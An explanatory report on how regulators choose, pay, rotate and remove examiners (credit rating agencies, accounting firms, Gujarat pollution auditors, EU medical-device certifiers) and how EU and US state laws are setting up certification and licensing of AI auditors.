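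The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, reported in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. The Commission called the three agencies "key enablers of the financial meltdown". A Senate subcommittee looked only at securities backed by subprime loans, which went to borrowers with poor credit, and found that more than 90% of the triple-A ratings from 2006 and 2007 had fallen to junk, meaning below investment grade.

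Fees were not the only possible cause of bad ratings, since the agencies' models also relied on data from decades in which American house prices had rarely fallen. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that suggest fees affected ratings. In one, the team that monitored an agency's existing ratings judged complex debt securities more accurately than its customer-facing team, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The other compared ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

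### What the Dodd-Frank Act changed

After the crisis, Congress tried to end the agencies' legal privilege. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 deleted references to ratings from several federal statutes. It also required every federal agency to remove them from its rules and find other ways to judge whether a borrower was sound. The SEC dropped them from the capital rule for brokers in December 2013, 38 years after it put them in. State insurance regulators, whom the Act did not bind, still use ratings.

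One attempt to make the agencies more accountable failed within days. The Act exposed them to lawsuits as experts if an issuer quoted their ratings in its official sales documents. The agencies refused to let issuers quote them, and nobody else could supply ratings. SEC rules required ratings in the documents for publicly sold asset-backed securities (claims on pools of loans such as mortgages or car loans), so sales of new ones stopped. The SEC gave way in July 2010, telling Ford's lending arm that it would not enforce the requirement for six months, and in November it extended that promise indefinitely.

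The three agencies have lost very little of the market as a whole. They issued 98.8% of all outstanding ratings in 2007, according to the SEC (2025), and 94.2% at the end of 2023. *S&P, Moody's and Fitch Dominate Ratings Market*, published by Inside Mortgage Finance (2012), gives the SEC's figure two years after the Act as 96%. The overall number conceals large differences between kinds of debt:

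| Ratings outstanding at the end of 2023 | S&P, Moody's and Fitch | All other agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Government securities | 98.9% | 1.1% |
| Financial institutions | 88.6% | 11.4% |
| Other companies | 86.4% | 13.6% |
| Asset-backed securities | 67.2% | 32.8% |
| Insurance companies | 58.6% | 41.4% |
| All ratings | 94.2% | 5.8% |

More than three quarters of all ratings are of government securities, mostly small bonds issued by American towns and public bodies. Without these, the three agencies' share is about 79%. Their share of asset-backed securities has fallen far below the 91% that Inside Mortgage Finance reported in 2012, partly because DBRS, a smaller agency, recently reclassified many of its government securities ratings as asset-backed.

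Competition looks weaker when measured by revenue. The three took 91.9% of the revenue of all SEC-registered agencies in 2023. In the European Union they had 90.3% of the market by turnover that year, according to ESMA's *CRA Market Share Report* (2024). An EU issuer that wants two or more ratings must consider hiring an agency with no more than 10% of the market, and must document its decision if it doesn't hire one. The rule has barely affected the three agencies' combined share, which was also 90.3% in 2022. Their British share was 91.6% in 2024, according to the FCA's *Credit Rating Agency UK market share report for 2024*.

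Sibthorpe, in *Finishing What Congress Started*, blames private contracts for how little difference the change in the law made. Many pension funds, mutual funds and insurers have investment guidelines that require a rating from S&P or Moody's, and sometimes Fitch. The iBoxx bond indices, which S&P owns and many funds track, count only these three agencies' ratings. In a sample of 5,588 investment-grade bonds of American companies, S&P had rated 94% and Moody's 99%. Even the Federal Reserve at first accepted only the three agencies' ratings when it began lending to companies during the pandemic in 2020.

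Sibthorpe works for DBRS, which would gain business if funds rewrote their guidelines. Investors may also prefer the large agencies because they have decades of comparable ratings. Still, his explanation fits the pattern in the table fairly well. The bank that assembles an asset-backed security can easily choose different agencies for each deal, and newcomers have made progress in that market. But an ordinary company returns to the same investors, who have the same guidelines, every time it borrows.

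### Who gets removed

The Dodd-Frank Act also gave the SEC an office that examines every registered agency each year. At one small agency, examiners found that a senior employee involved in sales had discussed with an analyst the need to change numerous ratings, and that the agency then called an unscheduled meeting to change them. But a medium-sized agency failed to apply all the proper methods to one borrower for about five years, and examiners evidently missed the mistake several times before the agency itself discovered it in 2023 and told the SEC. The SEC does not name the agencies in these findings, so investors cannot act on them.

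Egan-Jones issues less than 1% of ratings and takes much of its income from investors. In 2013 the SEC barred it from rating government debt and asset-backed securities as a recognised agency because it had exaggerated its experience. The firm later applied to return, and in March 2026 the SEC questioned whether it had the money and management to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt*, 2026). In August the company outlined "its path to registration" in a statement, which suggests that the SEC had not readmitted it.

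The large agencies paid fines instead. S&P settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.4 billion in 2015, and Moody's for $864 million two years later. The only notable exclusion came in January 2015, when S&P agreed to stop rating one type of commercial mortgage security for a year. Egan-Jones' misconduct was real, and its ban may have been right. But its ratings did far less damage than the large agencies' mortgage ratings, and it has been out of two markets for more than a decade.

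### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

Prosecutors showed no such restraint with Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, with about 28,000 employees in the United States. In 2000 it earned $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services. When the SEC began to investigate Enron in October 2001, Andersen staff shredded files. The Justice Department charged the whole firm with obstructing justice, clients left, and a jury convicted it in June 2002. By the end of August it had stopped auditing public companies.

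The Supreme Court unanimously overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005 because the judge had misdirected the jury, but by then the firm had no business to return to. An appeal that takes three years cannot protect a gatekeeper whose customers leave within weeks, which is one reason to prefer removing a gatekeeper in stages when the danger allows it.

Most of Andersen's large clients moved to the remaining four firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. In 2003 the General Accounting Office, Congress's investigative agency, calculated that the four audited more than 78% of US public companies, which made 99% of all public companies' sales. A multinational often has fewer than four firms to choose from. One is already its auditor, and another may have to decline because it sells the company consulting services that would compromise its independence.

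Andersen's collapse left four large audit firms instead of five, which made losing another much more harmful and affected how governments treated the next offender. In 2005 KPMG admitted that it had helped wealthy clients evade billions of dollars in tax. Prosecutors could have charged the firm, as they had charged Andersen, but they let it pay $456 million and accept an outside monitor. The attorney general explained that a conviction could hurt innocent employees and even the national economy.

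Germany found a middle course after the payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 with €1.9 billion missing. EY had approved Wirecard's accounts for about a decade. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY's German firm €500,000 and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies and similar clients, but let it keep its existing clients. Google similarly refused only new certificates from Entrust, but Entrust's old certificates soon expired, whereas EY could take on new clients of this kind again once its ban ended.

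### Rotating firms and rotating partners

If removing a firm is too disruptive, a regulator can at least limit how long it stays with each client. A 2014 EU regulation generally requires listed companies, banks and insurers to change their audit firm after ten years. Governments can extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The outgoing firm cannot audit the company again for four years.

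A company can also keep its audit firm and change only the partner, the senior accountant who leads the work. The same EU regulation requires this after seven years, and US law requires it after five. A new partner may notice things the old one had stopped questioning. But the new partner works for the same firm, which still wants to keep the client and would be embarrassed to find errors in its past audits. A new firm has less reason to defend the old firm's work.

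The United States has repeatedly decided against requiring companies to rotate audit firms. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former SEC chairmen recommended rotation to Congress before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress only ordered a study. In 2003, the General Accounting Office concluded that mandatory rotation might not be the most efficient way to make auditors more independent. Nearly all the large audit firms it surveyed expected the first year with a new client to cost over 20% more than later years, but these firms had a stake in the outcome because each had long-standing clients to lose. The audit regulator created by the Act raised the idea again in 2011. The House of Representatives voted to forbid it in 2013, and the regulator dropped the project in 2014.

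Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975, so it has the longest record of the effects. In *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015) studied Italian companies that could keep the same audit firm for at most nine years. New auditors worked about 17% more hours than normal in their first year but charged about 16% less, presumably to win the client, and then raised their fees above the normal level. Outgoing auditors charged 7% more in their final year. The quality of reported profits was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years, as one would expect if new auditors need time to learn a client's business. However, researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they estimate it roughly from how far profits depart from what a company's cash flows and size would predict.

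Evidence on whether changing audit partners improves audits is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, examined how often auditors of Chinese listed companies made them correct their draft accounts. Corrections were more common in a departing partner's last year and in the new partner's first. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to fix any problems in them. *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2021), which used the US regulator's records of partners, found on average no decline in quality the longer a partner stayed, and little benefit from a fresh look.

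Rotating firms might achieve so little partly because an auditor early in its term still has many years of fees to lose. Suppose that an auditor earns €1 million a year from a client and must leave after ten years. If it angers the client in the second year, it risks losing eight more years of fees, or €8 million. In the ninth year it risks only €1 million. The limit therefore leaves the auditor under strong financial pressure to please the client until near the end of the term, and the pressure is greatest at the beginning, when the auditor knows the client least.

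### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an examiner comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly report from a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's air and waste water, and sends the results to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules already included several of the usual safeguards. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, the regulator could strike off a dishonest auditor, and no audit firm could serve the same plant for more than three years in a row.

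Duflo and colleagues found that plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly chose about half of them for a new system that had four parts:

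- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made surprise visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically within two weeks. The auditors knew about these back-checks but not when they would happen.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

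Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, which let the researchers measure how much those auditors had been lying. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for fine airborne particles, while the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. The auditors seem to have picked numbers that would pass without looking too good.

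Across all pollutants, the old system's auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, 15 of them in the second year. They reported more truthfully at the plants where the central fund paid them, and across all pollutants were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading there as within the limit. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. If a regulator had struck off the worst auditors but kept the old system, their successors would probably have misreported too.

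Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few very dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11.

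The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants made nearly all of the reductions, because honest reports changed what plants did only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close plants or cut off their electricity or water in over 70% of cases where a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from cleaner surroundings.

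### Four changes in one package

Every plant under the new system got all four changes, so the trial could not measure how much each contributed. That would have required groups of plants with different combinations of the changes, and 473 plants were too few.

Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, but not elsewhere, at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy. This suggests that accuracy pay had its own effect, though something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check them there too.

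The changes may also work only in combination. Suppose that an auditor who reports honestly loses the plant's business with probability p, that this business and any referrals are worth V, and that skipping the measurements saves c. Suppose also that somebody detects a false report with probability d, and that the auditor then loses L. A false report pays if

pV + c > dL

In this invented example, p is 50%, V is 100,000 rupees, c is 20,000 and L is 200,000. The chance of detection is 2% without back-checks and 20% with them.

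| Rules | Gain from a false report | Expected loss | Does lying pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant chooses and pays | 70,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Rotation halves the value of future business | 45,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment only | 20,000 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Back-checks only | 70,000 | 40,000 | Yes |
| Random assignment and back-checks | 20,000 | 40,000 | No |

With these numbers, neither random assignment nor back-checks would achieve anything alone, but together they would make honesty the better choice. Duflo and colleagues make the same argument without the arithmetic. If nobody checks, an auditor can take higher pay and still not do the work, and back-checks do little if a reputation for leniency still attracts customers. A regulator that copied only the cheapest part of the Gujarat system could easily see little improvement.

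### Who chooses and who pays

A captured examiner protects the same clients at every visit, so rotation, the usual remedy, should help. But if the client also chooses the next examiner, it can look for one that will also protect it, and every firm that hopes for future work has a reason to do so. Gujarat's three-year limit had been in place for years, yet false reporting was widespread. The trial did not compare plants with and without the limit, so reporting might have been even worse without it.

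The Senate's version of the Dodd-Frank Act would have created a board to assign a rating agency to each new asset-backed security, but the final Act required a study first. The SEC's *Office of Credit Ratings Reports and Studies* lists the resulting report to Congress, from December 2012. The SEC never introduced an assignment system. New York's attorney general had made a smaller change in 2008, when he got the agencies to agree to payment in advance. A bank could then no longer withhold the whole fee from an agency whose early opinion it disliked, though it still chose which agencies to ask.

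In every market Duflo and colleagues knew of in 2013, the audited party hired its own auditor. South Korea has since moved further away from this arrangement than most countries. Under a law that took effect in 2018, many listed companies there choose their auditor for six years, and the financial regulator then appoints one for the next three. The company pays the auditor throughout, and Korean companies have complained that appointed auditors charge more. Some AI bills also propose rotating auditors, pooling audit fees or assigning auditors to companies.

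Whoever assigns the auditors gains power. A captured agency could send lenient auditors to its friends and strict ones to everyone else. A public lottery among qualified auditors would prevent most of this, though it would sometimes assign auditors to businesses they do not understand. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than one year may be better for financial audits, because every new auditor has to learn the client's books. They also warn that their results cover only two years, and that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude.

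Back-checks are harder to copy for credit ratings than assignment is. In Gujarat a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later, but nobody can measure a bond's risk of default so soon. Because a sound borrower sometimes defaults through bad luck, a regulator also has to compare many ratings with actual defaults over many years. Sibthorpe wants the SEC to publish such a comparison for every agency, as he says regulators in Britain, Canada, Australia and the EU already do. It would have helped little with the mortgage securities of 2006, which investors bought years before anyone could count the defaults.

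## European product certifiers: making every incumbent qualify again

American regulators dealt with credit rating agencies one at a time and left the largest in place. The European Union was more drastic with the bodies that certify medical devices. A 2017 law required every certifier to pass a new examination or lose its authority.

### What notified bodies do

Under EU law, the maker of a simple bandage may itself declare that the product complies, but the maker of a breast implant or a pacemaker needs a certificate from a notified body. This is a usually private organisation that an EU country has examined and authorised to certify products. It is called "notified" because the country, after checking the organisation, officially notifies the European Commission and the other EU members, according to *Notification*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

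Manufacturers choose and pay their notified bodies, as companies do with their auditors. Because each certificate is valid throughout the EU, a manufacturer could look anywhere in it for the most lenient certifier, and one careless national authority could endanger patients in every member country.

### The breast implant scandal

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, told its notified body that it filled its breast implants with medical-grade silicone gel from the supplier Nusil, but for years it filled many of them with a cheaper industrial gel. More than 400,000 women in 68 countries received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French court overturns ruling in implant suit*.

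The notified body was TÜV Rheinland of Cologne. Its auditors visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment. They checked PIP's procedures and paperwork, which named the approved gel, but did not test the implants or inspect the company's business records. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, later told police that staff hid the evidence before each visit. In March 2010 inspectors from the French medicines agency, alerted by reports of ruptured implants, inspected the factory and uncovered the fraud. TÜV then suspended PIP's certificates.

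Simple arithmetic would have exposed PIP much earlier, because the company bought far too little Nusil gel for the number of implants it sold.

### Thirteen years in court

A commercial court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded 1,700 women about $3,300 each. An appeals court overturned the ruling two years later, so hundreds of women had to repay the money. TÜV had always maintained that its job was to inspect the manufacturing process, not the implants themselves, according to Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015).

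Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, sued TÜV for €40,000. According to the London barristers at Brick Court Chambers, she argued that delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the wrong silicone. Her case went to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in February 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but had to act once they had evidence that a device might break the rules. Schmitt lost in the German courts that June.

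France's supreme court applied the same test in 2018 and reached a different result. It held that TÜV should have investigated further because TÜV had stated that it checked PIP's raw-material records (Jones Day, *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies*, 2019). The same year, a final criminal ruling recognised TÜV as a victim of PIP's fraud (Medtech Insight, *French Supreme Court Finalizes PIP Fraud Rulings And Executive Sentencings*, 2018). The two findings are compatible because a certifier that was deceived may also have been careless.

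In February 2021 an appeals court ordered TÜV to pay more than 13,000 women €3,000 each (DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021)). Other appeals courts reached very different decisions that year. In May 2023 the supreme court quashed all or part of these judgments and sent the dispute to an appeals court in Lyon, according to TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023). Thirteen years after the fraud came to light, other certifiers still could not tell from the French cases how much such a failure would cost them.

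### Surprise visits and joint assessments

In September 2013, well before the courts had finished, the Commission recommended that notified bodies make unannounced visits to manufacturers at least once every three years. It explained in the recommendation, which Lexaris reproduces, that notified bodies had been interpreting the existing rules differently.

A regulation passed the same day changed how countries authorised certifiers. Previously, each national authority had examined its own applicants, and it might well have wanted to keep a local employer in business. The regulation introduced joint assessments, in which experts from the Commission and other EU countries took part. The home country still made the decision, but outsiders could see its evidence and object.

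About 80 notified bodies certified medical devices when these reforms began. By 2017 fewer than 60 remained.

The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then ended all existing designations (countries' authorisations of notified bodies). Each certifier that wanted to continue had to apply as if it were new and go through a joint assessment. It would then face a complete re-examination after three years and every four years from then on. Mezher (2017), in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies*, reports that the PIP case heavily influenced the new law.

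The regulation also made unannounced visits compulsory, though only once every five years. For the riskiest devices, auditors must now check, where appropriate, that the quantity of materials a manufacturer buys matches the number of devices it makes, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

### Too few certifiers, too many certificates

Certifiers could apply from November 2017. The first designation, for the British firm BSI, took about 14 months. *Medical Device Survey 2025* (2026), by the certifiers' trade association Team-NB, reports only 18 designated bodies in 2020, 25 in 2021 and 36 in 2022. A firm that applied on the first day and qualified in 2022 waited more than four years.

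Meanwhile, every device with an old certificate needed a new one, under stricter rules, from this much smaller group. Manufacturers originally had until May 2024. In 2020 the EU postponed the start of the regulation by a year, to May 2021, because of the pandemic. In March 2023 it extended the old certificates to the end of 2027 for the riskiest devices and the end of 2028 for most others, provided the manufacturer applied for a new certificate by May 2024.

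The latest official figures come from the Austrian National Public Health Institute's survey of all the notified bodies, *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026). The count for February 2026 includes one body that certifies only laboratory tests.

| Date | Notified bodies | Applications so far | Certificates so far | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
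| March 2023 | 39 | 10,818 | 2,951 | 27 |
| February 2024 | 45 | 20,424 | 6,978 | 34 |
| February 2025 | 51 | 28,489 | 12,177 | 43 |
| February 2026 | 53 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

The gap of nearly 15,000 is a poor measure of the backlog, because about 9,700 applications were for changes to certificates that manufacturers already had, the bodies had refused almost 1,000 applications, and one application can lead to several certificates. The bodies issued about 5,800 certificates in the last of these years. If the gap did measure the backlog, clearing it at that rate would take about two and a half years even if nobody applied again, too late for the 2027 deadline.

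Most bodies take 13 to 18 months after signing the contract to certify a manufacturer's quality system. If they also have to assess the product, nearly a third take 19 to 24 months. Manufacturers cause some of this delay. Only 14 of the 52 bodies that certify devices said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete.

### Was it worth it?

The strongest argument for making every certifier requalify is that no authority had to prove a case against any one of them. A weak body that had never been caught in a scandal still had to show foreign experts that it was competent. Many bodies disappeared between 2012 and 2020, and only some eventually qualified.

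However, a certifier can leave for reasons that have little to do with quality. LRQA, a long-established British firm, gave up certifying medical devices in 2019 without obtaining the new designation. An expensive examination deters small, careful firms as well as bad ones, while a large firm with a poor record can afford to prepare for it. Requalification did not remove TÜV Rheinland, the certifier in the PIP scandal, which qualified in 2019. It may have improved a great deal since its last visit to PIP, and the old rules had not generally required the checks it skipped. There is no good measure of whether the remaining certifiers catch more unsafe devices than those that left.

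The drawbacks are easier to see. More than half of medical device companies in the EU have cut their product ranges to cope with the new rules, according to a study by the consultancy EY for the Commission (reported in RAPS's *Team-NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates issued*). Some of the products they dropped were probably safe but earned too little to justify a new certificate. A manufacturer whose device was certified in spring 2021, under old rules that the EU considered inadequate, may be able to sell it until the end of 2028, seven and a half years after the assessment.

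As a safeguard, the 2023 extension required that, by September 2024, a requalified body take over the supervision of each device that still relied on an old certificate. Certifiers that had not qualified lost their remaining role, although the certificates they had issued stayed valid. Removing them took more than 14 years from the discovery of the fraud, but this approach avoided pulling thousands of devices from hospitals at once.

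The shortage also weakened the checks on the certifiers. In 2023 the Commission lengthened the interval between their complete re-examinations from four years to five, partly to free experts for other work. If each re-examination catches every failure, the average time a failure goes undetected rises from two years to two and a half. In December 2025 the Commission proposed going further by replacing the five-year limit on device certificates with periodic reviews.

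Much of this trouble came from making the certifiers and their customers requalify at the same time, so demand for assessments was highest when the fewest bodies could do them. The EU could have re-examined the certifiers first and waited until, say, 40 had qualified before setting the manufacturers' deadline. Weak certifiers would have kept operating longer, but the EU might not have had to extend its deadlines. Manufacturers learned from those extensions that if they missed a deadline, the EU would probably move it.

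### Withdrawing a certifier under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act also relies on notified bodies. They must assess some biometric systems, which identify people by features such as their faces, and AI used as a safety component in certain products that already require outside certification, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, developers assess their own systems.

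artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 36* gives the procedure for a notified body that may no longer be fit for its role:

1. The national authority that supervises it must investigate without delay and hear its side.
2. If the authority confirms the failure, it must restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation, depending on how serious the failure is. It must immediately tell the Commission and the other EU countries.
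3. The body has 10 days to inform its customers.
4. The authority secures the body's files and reports within three months on how the decision affects existing certificates. It must order the body to suspend or withdraw any that it should not have issued.

A national authority might protect a local certifier, so the European Commission can investigate too. Under Article 37, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the Commission first asks the country to act. If the country doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certifier's designation, so a failed certifier keeps its designation only if both the national authority and the Commission allow it.

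Properly issued certificates can stay valid when the body that issued them is suspended. They can do so if the authority confirms within a month that they pose no risk and sets a timetable for fixing the problem, or if the body stops issuing certificates while it or a substitute continues to supervise the existing ones.

After a full withdrawal, sound certificates stay valid for nine months only if the authority in the developer's country confirms that the AI systems pose no risk, and another notified body takes immediate responsibility for them and finishes its own assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal. The authority can extend the certificates by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total.

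These rules give customers time to move, as Google did when it removed Entrust. A website could replace its certificate within minutes, but most device certifiers take 13 to 18 months to issue a new one. If AI assessments take as long, the replacement body will miss its 12-month deadline. Withdrawing a large body would be harder. Of the 41 device certifiers in Team-NB's survey, two had each issued more than 1,000 certificates under the new rules, and 33 had issued fewer than 300. If AI certification becomes as concentrated, the small bodies could not quickly take over a large one's customers.

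### Waiting for the first AI certifiers

No EU country appears to have designated a notified body for AI yet. The association Team-NB expected designation procedures to begin perhaps in early 2027, once the EU and its member states had adopted the necessary legislation (*Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*). Germany's law giving the Bundesnetzagentur its main role under the AI Act took effect only on 29 July 2026 (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026).

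The rules for high-risk AI systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because of a lack of technical standards for assessing the systems. An updated version of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) records that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard in October 2026.

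Team-NB doubts that even the postponement gives countries time to designate enough bodies, and those bodies time to assess enough systems. Its members would benefit from an easier procedure, but the worry seems reasonable, since the first device designation took 14 months.

The 2026 amendment temporarily allows certifiers that already work under certain EU product laws to assess AI as well, if their existing designation covered the Act's main requirements on independence and competence. They must apply for a separate AI designation by 28 January 2028, per the text on EUR-Lex. According to the amendment's preamble, the interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026. If authorities follow that wording, it will expire six months before the rules for AI in products begin, and a certifier that applied late could lose its authority to assess AI just as customers need it.

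The postponement also increases the number of AI systems exempt from certification. A developer that puts a system on the market before the relevant deadline can keep selling the same type and model without certification until it significantly changes the design. An unchanged system could stay on sale for years, much like a device with a prolonged certificate, although AI developers usually redesign their products more often than device makers do.

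General-purpose models, including frontier models, fall under a different part of the Act. The Commission alone supervises them, through its AI Office, and no notified body has to approve them before release. A notified body would become involved if, for example, a company built a medical device on such a model.

When a developer uses its own general-purpose model to build a high-risk system that needs outside assessment, such as certain biometric tools, the Commission is responsible for the assessment and delegates it to a notified body. If that body does poor work, the Commission can withdraw the task immediately. The developer no longer chooses the notified body but still pays it directly.

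## Laws and proposals for licensing AI auditors

The European Union can use certifiers that already work under its older product laws. The United States has few established AI auditors, so lawmakers there are trying to create the occupation and supervise it at the same time. Illinois now requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. California has passed two laws on who may do such work, Virginia has ordered a study, and a bill in Congress would license auditors nationally.

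### Why legislators want outside verifiers

Under most proposals for independent verification organisations (IVOs), the government defines the result it wants, such as an acceptably low risk of catastrophe. It then licenses private bodies to judge whether a developer has achieved that result. These bodies choose their own tests and can improve them without waiting for a new law. Fathom, a group that sponsored California's bill, says it developed the idea a decade ago. Its opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues that nobody can properly measure how fast AI is advancing, because the public depends on what developers choose to reveal.

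In *SB 813* (2026), California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gives an older example of what an outsider can find. After American Airlines opened its booking program to other airlines in the 1980s, an audit found that the program listed American's own flights first, even when they were longer or more expensive.

Californian legislators had already tried to require AI audits in early versions of four recent bills, including the state's main frontier AI law, but none became law with that requirement. Trade associations objected that AI auditors had no common standards, professional credentials or penalties for misconduct. The committee concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of rules on who may audit, what standards apply, and how auditors stay independent.

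### California approves auditors but requires no audits

California enacted SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026. SB 813 gives the Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the rules for designating IVOs. Applicants will have to show their qualifications and explain their methods. The agency must consider whether an applicant has expert staff, manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. The text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) lets an IVO charge those companies "reasonable market rates" if the fee does not depend on the result.

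The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending an IVO's designation. These must take into account broken standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity and any conduct that casts doubt on the IVO's integrity or competence. None of these automatically ends a designation. SB 813 does not require any developer to hire an IVO.

AB 1405 covers a larger group. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register with the agency before selling or conducting an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law. An auditor registers by paying an annual fee and describing its services and methods. The agency publishes this information with a notice that the state does not endorse the auditor.

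CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) gives the rules on conflicts of interest. An auditor may not take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, and it may not audit its own work. Nobody may audit an activity for which they had material responsibility as the client's employee in the previous 12 months. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after the audit, but the final text lets an individual apply for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

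The agency can remove an auditor from the register for any violation, but it must first give the auditor written notice and a reasonable chance to fix the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can satisfy the conflict-of-interest rules by following those of their own profession, and the state's accountancy board investigates complaints against them. An auditor that loses its IVO designation under SB 813 could apparently stay on the register and keep selling ordinary audits.

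The agency estimated that an earlier version of the register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

### What SB 813 lost on the way

The first AI version of SB 813 was much more ambitious. The state attorney general would have designated private bodies, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and withdraw certificates. If a certified model injured somebody, the developer could have defeated the lawsuit by proving, as an affirmative defence, that the model was certified at the time.

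The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would assume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. Later versions dropped the legal protection and moved the work to a new seven-member commission. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field. The final law gives the work to an existing agency, advised by working groups. In a lawsuit, an audit is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

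Legislators dropped the three-year term, and the enacted text sets no end date. Requiring IVOs to requalify every three years could have kept the average exposure time to 18 months, if every renewal had caught every failure. Each IVO must report annually on its methods, governance and funding, but it writes the report itself, and the agency does not have to make any decision in response.

Removing the liability protection probably made the law safer. A certificate that helps a developer in court is valuable even if a careless body issued it. Developers would have come to depend on certificates, much as bond issuers depended on recognised ratings, and the state would have hesitated to remove a large certifier. But the protection was also the main reason to hire an IVO. Without it, and with no duty to be audited, it is unclear how many developers will pay for one.

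### Illinois requires audits, and Virginia studies them

Illinois did the reverse of California, requiring audits without a scheme for approving auditors. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 315, signed on 6 July, as the first state law to mandate independent audits of frontier developers. The law applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must hire an outside auditor every year, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

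The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that the auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. The audit report must name the staff involved, describe the methods and disclose conflicts of interest.

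The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report, according to the technology supplier Carahsoft. A developer that breaks the law can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law. Published summaries of the law mention no licence that an auditor could lose for poor work, so the attorney general's main recourse in such a case seems to be against the developer that hired the auditor.

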